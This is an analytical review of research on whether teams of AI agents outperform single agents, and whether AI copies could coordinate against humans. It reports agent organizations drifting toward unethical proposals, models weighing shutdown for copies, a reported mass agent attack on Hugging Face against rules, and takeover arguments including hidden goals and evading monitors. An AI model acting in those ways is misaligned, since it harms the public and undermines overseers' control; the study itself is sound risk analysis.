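The proof is that a single agent could write the same messages to itself, read them, and reach any conclusion the team could reach from them. A summary can omit important information but cannot add any that was not in the original.

Tran and Kiela compared single agents with five team designs on questions that require linking several facts, with equal limits on the tokens used for thinking. With 1,000 tokens, single agents answered 41.8 percent correctly on average, and debating teams, the best of the five designs, answered 38.8 percent. With 10,000 tokens, single agents and the best teams were practically tied. Teams did better only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, and in some comparisons that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the main experiment, where debate had a small lead.

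The teams' mistakes resemble those of human groups. When only the single agent was right, the team had often gone off track, considering about twice as many people, places and things. With one model, the team had found the answer in 23 of these 124 cases but failed to give it. Almaatouq's human groups also sometimes failed to submit the best solution they had found.

The theorem is about the best possible use of the information, but real models lose track of things in long or confusing text. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30 percent of the text with random words, the single agent still did better, but at 70 percent the team was clearly better. The experiment also left out tools, and all the material fit in one agent's context. It is good evidence against using a team to answer a question, but much weaker evidence against using one to search a thousand documents.

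### Whether a team makes use of its best member

Teams of AI agents often consist of copies of one model, so the best member is no more able than the average one. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) instead put four different models in each team. The models discussed a question for four rounds and then voted.

| Question set | Best single model | Team | Team told which member was best |
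|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams scored 6.3 to 41.1 percent below an ideal team that always picks a member with the right answer. Compared with the best single model, teams did much worse only on MATH-500. Their other losses could be due to chance, since each set had only 100 questions. Teams usually beat the best single model when they were told which member was best on each question, but nobody would have that information in practice.

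The result was worse when one agent had private knowledge. In one exercise, a team ranked 15 items by their usefulness to people adrift at sea, and one member had the US Coast Guard's reasoning about every item. The team's ranking contained 56 percent more error than the expert's own. Telling the team who the expert was did not help. The other agents tended to propose a compromise between their own ranking and the expert's, and teams of eight did worse than teams of two. Earlier studies cited by Pappu and colleagues found that human groups usually match an expert once they know who it is. The agents tested were small models from 2024, and newer ones may defer more sensibly. The habit of compromise also had a benefit, since a member told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

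On ordinary questions, AI teams resemble human groups in the laboratory, which also tend to score close to their best member. The AI teams' largest gain, 28 percentage points in financial analysis, is similar to the gain of about 40 points that people made by discussing the four-card problem in the later experiments. The AI gain is in one way more impressive, because the AI teams were supposed to have no more computation than one agent, while the human groups spent several times as many working hours as one person. But a human firm gains most from combining skills that no single person has time to learn, and copies of one model have all had the same training.

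### Organizations that follow the rules less

A team can also score higher by doing things that a single agent would refuse to do. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with what they call AI organizations, in which agents have different roles, communicate and work toward a common goal. Both ran the same model on 12 tasks.

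Ten of the tasks were for a consultancy, whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a business proposal. Shen and colleagues based these on large enforcement actions by US federal agencies. In one, a regional bank wanted more customers and higher profits. The lender Countrywide Financial had pursued the same goal through discriminatory lending, which led to a $335 million settlement. The other two tasks were for a software team, whose project managers assigned work and whose coders approved each other's changes. One task was to build a news recommender that maximized views, using data in which false stories attracted more views. The other was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

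The researchers directly measured views, costs, false stories and missed cases for the software. A language model graded the proposals on business value and on adherence to the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations scored higher on average than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on the 7-point adherence scale. Part of that gap came from refusals, which received perfect marks, but 2.27 points remained without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals also judged the organizations' work less ethical, though by a smaller margin than the language model did.

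Shen and colleagues begin their explanation with the division of tasks. An agent that only had to project revenue did not consider whether the plan was legal, while a single agent worked on the whole problem. Single agents usually built safeguards into the news recommender, such as a filter for sensational headlines, but the organizations almost never did.

The agents also failed to correct one another. When some consultancy agents raised ethical concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. This reverses the pattern in Tomasello's account of human evolution, in which people avoided selfish partners. In the software team, one coder proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation, and a second coder approved it despite having written a more balanced strategy.

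The result depends heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the consultancy's shortfall in adherence shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its advantage in business score from 0.55 to 0.06, while single agents barely changed. Much of the organizations' apparent effectiveness had probably come from proposing what single agents would not, just as a bank can raise its profits by lending illegally without being better run. The sepsis task showed the same pattern, but the gap in the news task stayed as large as before. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no clear gap, and organizations of GPT-5-mini did badly because the agents could not format their emails.

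The study also did not ensure that the single coder and the organization used the same amount of computation, although the single coder got extra iterations because it had more to do. The study is stronger evidence that well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved organization than that organizations are more capable than single agents.

### What laboratories report about their own systems

In 2025 Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* justified using many agents by comparing them to human societies, which became far more capable through collective intelligence. In the company's internal tests, a team of several Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary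 chat. ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude* reports that token use accounted for 80 percent of the variation in performance.

That last figure suggests that much of the gain came from using more tokens, but a single agent might not have been able to make use of them. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested this for programs that come with machine-checked proofs. An agent working step by step did better to start a second, independent attempt once it had made about 22 calls to the model. A team that divided the proof into smaller goals and shared its progress did better to continue with one attempt until about 1,200 calls. Teams may therefore have their clearest advantage when they can use a lot of compute and a computer can check each part.

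*From AGI to ASI* estimates that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs 15 times as much computation as another would cost no more in two years than the smaller job does now. Single agents would become cheaper at the same rate.

One of the largest recent projects ran almost 2,000 agents at once (1,946, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing*, 2026). The agents analyzed data from an experiment in which scientists disrupted 1,947 disease-related genes in mice and measured the effects in about 7.7 million brain cells, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes how the company and two partners divided the analysis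 among the agents. Experts who compared reports without knowing their origin preferred the distributed system's in 75 percent of cases, according to DoNews' *OpenAI等用数千AI智能体32分钟解析小鼠全脑CRISPR图谱* (2026), an automatically generated summary.

If every agent worked for the full 32 minutes, the project took about 1,040 agent-hours, or 43 days of continuous work for one agent. Finishing in half an hour is an advantage, but the speed came mainly from dividing the work gene by gene, which requires little cooperation. The proposed explanations still need laboratory tests.

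The start-up Acyclic Labs found that models sometimes coordinated so badly that a swarm did worse than a single agent, according to TrustList's *SwarmBench by Acyclic Labs* (2026). The company sells tools for improving coordination, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

Records of how companies use agents cannot show whether the teams were worth having, because people do not assign jobs to teams at random. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams, but they had been given most of the tasks that use the most tokens, so the difference does not show that teams are more efficient. Companies could easily have the opposite bias and give teams the biggest and most valuable jobs. They are also more likely to announce successful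 projects than failed ones. To find out what teamwork added, a company would have to give the same jobs to a team and to a single agent with an equal budget, and check how each one got its results.

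## Whether AI populations could coordinate better than humans do

Teams of agents today often do no better than a single agent with the same budget, but future agents may coordinate much better. Some writers draw a worrying conclusion from the human case. If cooperation on a large scale gave humans power over the other apes, then agents that cooperate better than humans could gain power over humans. The argument needs four premises:

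1. Humans came to dominate other apes by cooperating on a large scale, and not because any one human was clever enough to do it.
2. AI agents will be able to coordinate better than humans can.
3. Agents will use this ability against people's interests, and not on behalf of the people who run them.
4. People will be unable to stop them, even with their own institutions and their own AI.

### No single clever human

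In his 2020 essay *AGIs as collectives*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo applies the opening premise to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as a person. Ngo writes that, from the chimpanzees' point of view, the problem was that millions of humans went through cultural evolution, which made humanity as a whole much more intelligent, and not that any one human was intelligent enough to take over the world.

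Ngo expects AI to follow a similar path. Even a developer who trains only one AGI will want to copy it many times to get more work done, and will also want the copies to share what they find. Ngo calls such a population a "collective AGI." Each member could play many roles, as a person can. The members could also redesign how they work together, which humans have found much easier than changing their own brains.

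Ngo does not conclude that a collective would be more dangerous than a single AGI that could do the same work. Members with different goals might work against each other. But competition among them could make the group more harmful, much as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

One weakness of the comparison with chimpanzees is that humans already form armies of strangers, while chimpanzees do not. AI agents that coordinated somewhat better than humans would therefore have a much smaller advantage in cooperation than humans have over chimpanzees. Another weakness is that some of the human advantage may have come from better reasoning.

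### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copying is the most obvious advantage agents have over people. A company that wants another engineer as good as its best one has to find or train one, but a developer can copy an agent and everything it remembers for the cost of running the copy. *From AGI to ASI* lists this among the advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power.

However, a copy adds little if it repeats the original's work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that if two research teams produce the same paper, the second paper is almost worthless.

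Copies also have the same weaknesses. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models a firm that needs both coding and writing, and measures its competence by the harmonic mean of its workers' average skills, which is low if either average is low. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8 alone, as does a writer with the opposite scores. Together they average 5 at each skill, for a competence of 5. By the same formula, an agent that scores 4 at both would beat either person alone, but a thousand copies of it would still have a competence of only 4. Developers could train some copies as specialists, but these would no longer be exact copies.

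Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a practical consequence. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent, even though at least one of the models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions.

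*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on forecasts of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro contrasts this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the 0.77 overstates how alike the models think, because they all faced the same unpredictable outcomes. Two forecasters who independently answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The human figures also come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

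### How much a vote among models is worth

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of a vote. If *n* voters' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their votes are worth about

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. However many such models voted, they could never be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

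To see what this does to accuracy, suppose that each of nine models is right 70 percent of the time. On a share *r* of questions, they all give the same answer, and on the rest they err independently. This makes the correlation between any two of them exactly *r*. A majority of nine independent voters would be right 90.1 percent of the time, so the majority of these nine is right

0.7 × *r* + 0.901 × (1 − *r*)

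of the time.

| Correlation | Independent votes that nine are worth | Majority of nine is right | Majority of a huge crowd is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 86% | 94% |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 82% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 74% | 76% |

With a correlation of 0.39, the vote improves on a single model by 12 percentage points instead of 20. With a correlation of 0.8, it improves by only 4 points, and a million more voters would add just 2. Copies of one model probably make more similar errors than models from different companies do, so they should gain even less from voting.

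People's errors are also correlated, but apparently less so than the models' errors. *Nine Judges* found that panels of human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. Humans therefore currently seem to have the advantage in pooling judgments.

The similarity that makes copies of an AI agent poor at catching one another's mistakes could make them very good at solving coordination problems. In a stag hunt that needs a thousand hunters, each has to be almost certain that all the others will take part. An agent that knows the others are copies of itself, with the same information, can expect them to choose as it does. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) points out that sufficiently similar agents may be able to predict one another without much communication.

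### Whether copies share goals

Copies of a model that can predict each other may still have a reason to cheat unless they pursue the same outcome. Having the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) does not guarantee that they will. If one customer uses a model to sell a house and another uses the same model to buy it, the two copies have opposed tasks. Even copies with identical instructions can be rivals if each is trying to get credits for itself.

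Perrault and Wilder tested whether models favor their copies. Each model played an agent that earned credits by doing tasks and paid 10 credits a round for the computing it used. The agent would shut down permanently if its balance fell below zero. It then chose between packages that each set the work and pay for both itself and another agent, whose description varied.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted shutdown if this gave 10,000 extra credits to an agent described as its "continuation." It almost never did so for a "fork," although the prompt used otherwise identical language for both. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every agent, regardless of the agent's weights, except one that spent its spare credits on video games. In another version, where the researchers said that the simulation would run many times and that a model's average credits would measure its success, Fable began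 to favor its copies and Sol became more selfish.

The credits were imaginary, and Perrault and Wilder doubt that the results predict behavior elsewhere. But the experiment, in which one word mattered more to Sol than an exact duplicate of its memory, is good evidence that copies don't automatically treat one another as a single self.

Perrault and Wilder also explain that an agent helping copies of itself because they share its goals should stop when their interests conflict, whereas an agent that cares about the group itself should continue. Developers may be able to prevent cooperation based on shared goals by giving copies opposed tasks, but this would not prevent cooperation based on care for the group.

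### Fast communication and shared learning

People have to put their thoughts into words to share them, which is slow and leaves much out. An apprentice may need years to learn what a master knows. Ngo notes that AI agents could exchange data as fast as their hardware allows. *From AGI to ASI* adds that copies of an AI could share the weight updates they get from training, so that what one copy learned would change all of them.

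In Henrich's model of human skill, imperfect copying usually loses skill but occasionally improves it. If AI agents copied exactly, α and β in his equation would be zero, so a population of any size would keep its skills but could improve them only by deliberately trying different approaches. If every agent also adopted each discovery immediately, they might all follow one line of research, as the fully connected groups did in Derex and Boyd's medicine game.

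*From AGI to ASI* also notes that a record of another agent's experience may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. The record shows what followed that agent's choices, but not necessarily why it made them or what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

Most agents do not yet communicate in these faster ways. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that human language limits coordination between agents and that training a model to predict the next word does not prepare it to work with others. The paper asks whether developers should build new models designed for shared intentionality. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent did with the same total workload.

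Developers have a strong incentive to fix this. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that developers will train agents to coordinate, and estimates that most economically relevant tasks can be divided among several agents. But training agents together may not be enough. Imas and colleagues cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who says such agents easily settle into working separately instead of dividing the labor.

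Faster communication would also make agents harder to supervise, because people cannot read raw data from inside a model the way they can read messages in English. Ngo suggests limiting how much agents can send one another to make them easier to understand. A developer might therefore have to choose between the best possible coordination and a team that people can follow.

### Merging two AIs into one

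In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed that AIs could cooperate in a way that people cannot. Two companies that want to work together can trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which makes it harder to keep employees working for the company's benefit. Two AIs could instead build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals and give it everything they own.

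For example, suppose one AI scores plan X at 10 and plan Y at 0, another scores them the opposite way, and both score a compromise at 7. A successor that weighted their scores equally would rate X and Y at 5 each and the compromise at 7, so it would carry out the compromise. Neither original AI could break the deal afterward, because neither would control anything. Dai thought this might lead a whole society of AIs to merge voluntarily into one.

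The proposal works only if an AI has goals it can write down as scores. In a neural network, whatever serves as a goal may be spread through millions of weights that also store knowledge and skills, and may be impossible to separate out. The goals may also be too unstable to average. GPT-5.6 Sol's willingness to sacrifice itself changed when the other agent was a "fork" instead of a "continuation," so it is unclear which preference a merger should include.

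The AIs would also have to trust each other when they merge. Each could gain by exaggerating how much it liked its own plan. If the first AI claimed to score X at 15, X would average 7.5 and the successor would choose it over the compromise. Each AI would also have to check that the successor had the agreed goals. Dai argued that checking a new AI while building it would be much easier than checking what an existing one is running. That is plausible for an ordinary program, but the builders of neural networks cannot reliably read goals from the weights. More advanced AIs might learn to do this, though they might also get better at hiding their goals.

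Dai considered a second method, in which AIs stay separate but rewrite themselves to share a combined goal. They might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. Dai noted that the process could stop when only two groups were left, since no third party would remain. Human owners are another obstacle, because an AI that still let its developer correct it or switch it off could not give all its resources to a joint successor without the developer's consent.

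### Firms without the cost of managing people

Copies of an AI could benefit from sharing goals without merging. Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees shirk, hide information and compete for promotion, so employers pay to monitor them. A company staffed by AGIs that all shared its chief executive's goals would avoid most of this cost. Dai saw no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI's perfectly loyal parts could also keep secrets better than employees can.

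Imas and colleagues express a similar idea in an equation. In their example, the number of workers at which output per worker is highest is

1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1,

where *c* measures how well the workers coordinate. With a *c* of 0.75, the best size is 6 workers. It rises to 174 at 0.99 and 1,749 at 0.999. If *c* is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so in a large enough market a single giant firm takes over. Raising the workers' other skills makes each one more productive but leaves the best size unchanged.

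The equation shows how a small improvement in coordination could suddenly transform an economy, but it doesn't show that AI will make that improvement. Imas and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, and say that whether AI can pass the threshold is an empirical question. They think current models still coordinate poorly. Even in their scenario of superintelligent AI, human specialists keep jobs in a smaller market, at least at first.

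In a comment on Dai's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned how much shared goals would help coordination. Shah recalled that working in large companies had been difficult because the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily, not because he wanted something different from the company. Copies of an AGI would have the same goals but might still know different things. Dai replied that a company could let its divisions run themselves and coordinate them only when this was clearly worthwhile. Shah came to accept that conflicting interests are probably the larger problem. Dai kept some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that people can coordinate badly even when their values match perfectly.

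Shah also pointed out that laws already stop companies from gaining too much power. Dai expected competition between countries to weaken such laws, since a country that put its economy under one AGI might outgrow the rest. But Dai acknowledged that many Western intellectuals had once wrongly expected central planning to outperform markets.

### Agents that serve people and agents that oppose them

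Dai's giant company would still have human owners, and if its agents faithfully served them, those few people would gain power over everyone else. Shah therefore thought the argument should mainly increase concern about stable authoritarian governments. Rulers now depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order, and loyal AI agents could end that dependence. This would be a serious danger, but humans would still be in charge.

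For AI to dominate humans, agents would have to coordinate against their principals, but they would not need to agree on everything. Rival European governments met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to set rules for claiming African territory, and no African state took part. Agents with different owners and goals could similarly make a deal at people's expense.

People can limit coordination among AI agents in ways that chimpanzees could never limit it among humans. They decide what agents can see, which agents can communicate and which ones to keep running. They can also have some agents monitor others, although a monitor that is a copy of the agents it watches may overlook the same problems. Retraining a group could also be difficult because, as Ngo notes, developers may not be able to tell which member's behavior produced a bad result.

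These controls have already failed in at least one case. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated on an unapproved message board during a security test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Perrault and Wilder say that the public evidence does not show whether the agents valued the group's success or cooperated for other reasons. According to Imas and colleagues, the agents shared false beliefs about how the test was graded. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can coordinate on a large scale against their developer's rules, but weak evidence that they coordinate well or want power over people.

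The argument depends most on the premise that agents will coordinate against people. If agents coordinated far better than humans but each served its principal, they would change which humans held power. Agents that coordinated only about as well as humans could still be a serious threat if they shared an aim that conflicted with human interests, because there could be very many of them, already working inside companies and governments. Human conspirators have to find others who agree with them and risk exposure each time they ask, but if a training mistake gave a model such an aim, every copy could have it from the start.

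## Whether the cooperative account weakens the case for power from small gains in intelligence

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees also supports a forecast that a modest improvement in AI might bring a sudden leap in power. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) notes that the brains of human ancestors more than tripled in size in the last few million years. That growth was unusually fast for evolution, but modest compared with the power that humans gained over the planet. But if humans became powerful through culture and cooperation rather than greater individual intelligence, their history may not support this forecast.

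The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is a prominent defender of the forecast, which he debated with Paul Christiano, another AI researcher (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" that humans have, but not 10 percent of the human impact on the environment. No ape can drive a car, even with ten times as many accidents as a person. Natural selection can only have added a fairly small number of genes on the way from apes to humans, yet a brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals can also design nuclear plants. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in a mind's design can make it far more general, and that AI developers could come across such a change too.

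He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, a thousand neutrons will dwindle to practically none within 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.001, they will multiply to about 22 million. The physics is continuous, but a tiny change in the reactor makes an enormous difference to its output.

Yudkowsky accepts that culture mattered, since people needed new ideas as well as new brains to build a nuclear plant. But he thinks the ideas could accumulate quickly because human brains were already general enough to use them. This is close to Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides's view that humans survive by working out cause and effect.

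### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replies that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution was not selecting for it. Richard Ngo, who proposed the idea of a collective AGI, quotes this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and calls it the "changing selection pressures" argument. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on science, technology or accumulated culture. Evolution could therefore have passed over simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things for millions of years. Once evolution began to favor such changes, progress was rapid. Similarly, if a country that had only ever trained sprinters took up the marathon, its marathon times would improve dramatically for a few years, but this would not show that distance running naturally improves in leaps.

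Christiano gives two reasons why evolution selected only weakly for culture. Evolution cannot select for skills that will only become useful to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know even if their group gains a lot. The second reason is a free-rider problem, so the argument fits well with the cooperative account.

AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness throughout development. If general ability is useful, they will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, and weaker general systems will have large effects before stronger ones exist. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense requires average growth of about 19 percent a year, several times today's rate.

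Christiano also argues that we can learn only so much about intelligence from the human leap. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that intelligence tends to come in sudden jumps, and then learns about humans and chimpanzees. Even if intelligence does not come in jumps, a change in selection could have produced the human leap. If the chance of a leap without jumps in intelligence was 80 percent, the 20 percent can rise to no more than 24 percent. If that chance was only 30 percent, it can rise to 45 percent. So the argument is strong only for people who would have found Christiano's story likely before they knew about the leap. Yudkowsky thinks theories that explain away awkward cases usually do not deserve that much confidence in advance.

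Yudkowsky adds that a different selection process might lead AI to develop differently, but not necessarily smoothly. One of his examples is that no earlier cryptocurrency had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and 10 percent of its transactions. But he chose his examples because they were sudden, so they show that jumps happen but not how often. Ngo mentions evidence from the research group AI Impacts that such jumps are rare in other technologies.

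*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* defends a weaker version of Yudkowsky's inference. Evolution moves in small steps, so if it produced a rapid gain in intelligence, some small changes to a mind's design must produce large gains. AI developers usually optimize narrow proxies for intelligence, such as scores on particular tasks, and might make such a change without expecting it. A commenter replied that evolution may have begun selecting for intelligence very late and then made steady progress, which would look sudden only against the whole history of life.

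### Why other animals have so little culture

Ngo tests Christiano's argument by asking why chimpanzees never developed advanced cultural skills, such as language and teaching. He considers three explanations and gives each a rough probability of being the most important.

- Evolution did not directly select for cultural skills, even though they would have helped (45 percent). Language needs both a speaker and a listener, speakers may lie, and listeners may not return the favor.
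- Cultural skills are not much use to animals with less general cognitive and social ability than humans (40 percent).
- Cultural skills are too complex for such animals to acquire (15 percent).

Of the three explanations, only the lack of direct selection supports Christiano's view. Under the other two, which have a combined probability of 55 percent, culture required other abilities to reach a threshold first. Culture could then have arrived abruptly even if evolution had favored it all along. Ngo also doubts that mistrust was enough to block culture, because altruism evolved in other animals despite similar problems, perhaps starting among relatives.

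Rohin Shah says in the comment *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* that simple changes of this kind must have existed, since humans evolved. He thinks the important question is whether AI developers would fail to find them.

Ngo thinks that developers might overlook something important. Researchers once dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*, and he doubts that anyone watching chimpanzees would have predicted how much cultural learning could achieve. Even developers who know what they want may be unable to specify it in training. If a new idea makes better use of computing power, discovering it later could cause a larger jump in AI capabilities, because more computing power will be available.

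He gives a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. If these are independent, there is only a 15 percent chance that both are true. But Christiano's argument only requires developers to find most of these changes before the gains accumulate, not to pursue every one continually. People can also fill in for whatever an AI lacks, as Ngo notes, so an AI can be useful long before it is well rounded.

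Cooperation is a plausible example of an overlooked skill, since standard training may not prepare models to work with others. If cooperation made humans powerful, AI developers may have been selecting for the wrong thing, much as evolution did, and AI could improve suddenly once they correct this. But developers have a strong commercial incentive to correct it, so they are unlikely to neglect cooperation for nearly as long as evolution did.

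### How slightly better copying could have a sudden effect

Ngo's suggestion that culture is of little use below some threshold draws on work by Lewis and Laland. If each generation has a chance *f* of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts an average of

1 / (1 − *f*)

generations. Raising *f* from 50 to 55 percent extends this only from 2 generations to 2.2. Raising it from 90 to 95 percent doubles it, from 10 generations to 20.

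The doubling matters because people can only improve a technique that still exists. Suppose each surviving technique gives rise to a new one every 15 generations on average. With 90 percent accuracy, a technique produces about 0.67 new ones before it is lost, so the line dies out after about three techniques. With 95 percent accuracy, it produces about 1.33, and the number of techniques can keep growing. These numbers are invented, but they show how a five-point gain in copying accuracy could turn stagnation into cumulative culture, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, without anyone becoming better at reasoning.

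A cultural explanation of human power therefore need not be gradual. Some evidence suggests that accurate copying matters. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory research, reports that cumulative culture is more likely when people can teach or talk to each other.

Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated 50 groups, each starting with ten individuals who could learn alone or from others. Larger brains could hold more knowledge but took more resources to maintain. In most simulations, individuals ended up learning mainly by themselves. Under a narrow range of conditions, including accurate copying, the growth of knowledge favored bigger brains, which could then hold more knowledge, and individuals came to depend almost entirely on learning from others. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason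 for larger brains*, found that a similar runaway process was more likely when some learned behaviors benefited the individual and others benefited the group.

These simulations show that an abrupt cultural takeoff is possible, but not that one happened. Muthukrishna and colleagues chose how accurately individuals copy others, so their model cannot show how quickly that accuracy rose among human ancestors. They also assume that a larger brain makes individuals better at learning alone, even if it evolved because of the benefits of social learning. If that is right, humans may reason much better than chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky thinks, because culture made larger brains worthwhile.

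Cooperation may have helped to start the process. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists joint attention, shared intentionality and social tolerance among the traits that may have made early copying more accurate. An ape that was slightly more tolerant, or that paid closer attention to what a companion was trying to show it, could then have crossed the threshold with hardly any change in its other abilities, so a small change would still have had an enormous effect.

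AI is already far past the threshold from unreliable to reliable copying, because a computer can copy a model or a text exactly. AI could still gain a lot from sharing knowledge, but not by crossing that threshold again.

### Whether AI already has the channel that humans opened

The AI researcher Quintin Pope also attributes the human leap to culture in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). In his account, animals lose what they have learned when they die, and other species pass information to the next generation only through their genes, which change very slowly. Humans also pass it on through culture. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while genetic evolution takes a single step. He estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches later generations, culture advances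 about 100,000 times faster than genes.

He argues that AI training has no comparable waste for a new channel to remove. Developers spend most of their computing power on one large model, rather than letting a model learn for billions of steps, deleting it, and keeping only a small change to the design of the next one. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with far more computation than the one before. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest. Recovering everything that went into them would therefore be useful but not transformative.

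The point about AI training does not depend on Pope's figures for culture, which are very uncertain. The figure of a ten-thousandth for the share of people's learning that survived is a guess, and if the share were only a billionth, culture would hardly be faster than genes.

Some of Pope's critics object that many animals already had channels of this kind. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers pass on microbes and hormones, and beavers leave dams to their descendants. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* says that researchers often count the improvement of pigeons' routes over generations as cumulative culture, and it reproduced that improvement in simulated navigators without sophisticated communication or thought. Neither beavers nor pigeons became dominant, so opening a channel cannot be enough for dominance.

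Pope's defenders can answer that these channels carry too little, and that only language can transmit general knowledge about the world. This is reasonable, but it makes the human leap look more like one powerful invention than the removal of a bottleneck. Culture may also have given humans a new way to search, through which they happened on fire, trade and symbols, each of which made further discoveries easier. Pope makes a good case that AI will not repeat the leap he describes, but a weaker case that humans made that leap.

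### Absorbing knowledge and adding to it

Other writers on AI distinguish the ability to innovate from the ability to absorb what others already know. If humans dominate because they innovate better, a small change in the brain may have made this possible, and AI could make a similar jump. If they dominate because they absorb culture better, a jump is less likely, because language models already absorb a great deal of culture from text. On the second view, the big change was from accumulating almost no knowledge to accumulating some. An AI that accumulated knowledge slightly faster than people would be like a brilliant professor whom anyone could copy. It would speed up the human economy but would not build a separate civilization overnight.

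Language models also had a stock of knowledge to learn from at the beginning, while apes did not. Better cultural learning was little use to apes without that stock, and they could not build it up without better cultural learning.

However, the two abilities are hard to separate. An educated person is better at both inventing things and following instructions. Comparing apes with children who grew up without human company does little to separate the abilities, because the apes grew up in conditions that suited them and the children did not. Intelligence also helps people cooperate, so it may have contributed to culture as well as to invention.

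Absorbing knowledge is also only part of how culture grows. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that Pope concentrates on how people produce and transmit ideas and neglects how they select the good ones and build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics because they can judge which ideas make sense. The agents on the German wikis had a channel between generations but did not select usernames and wording for quality.

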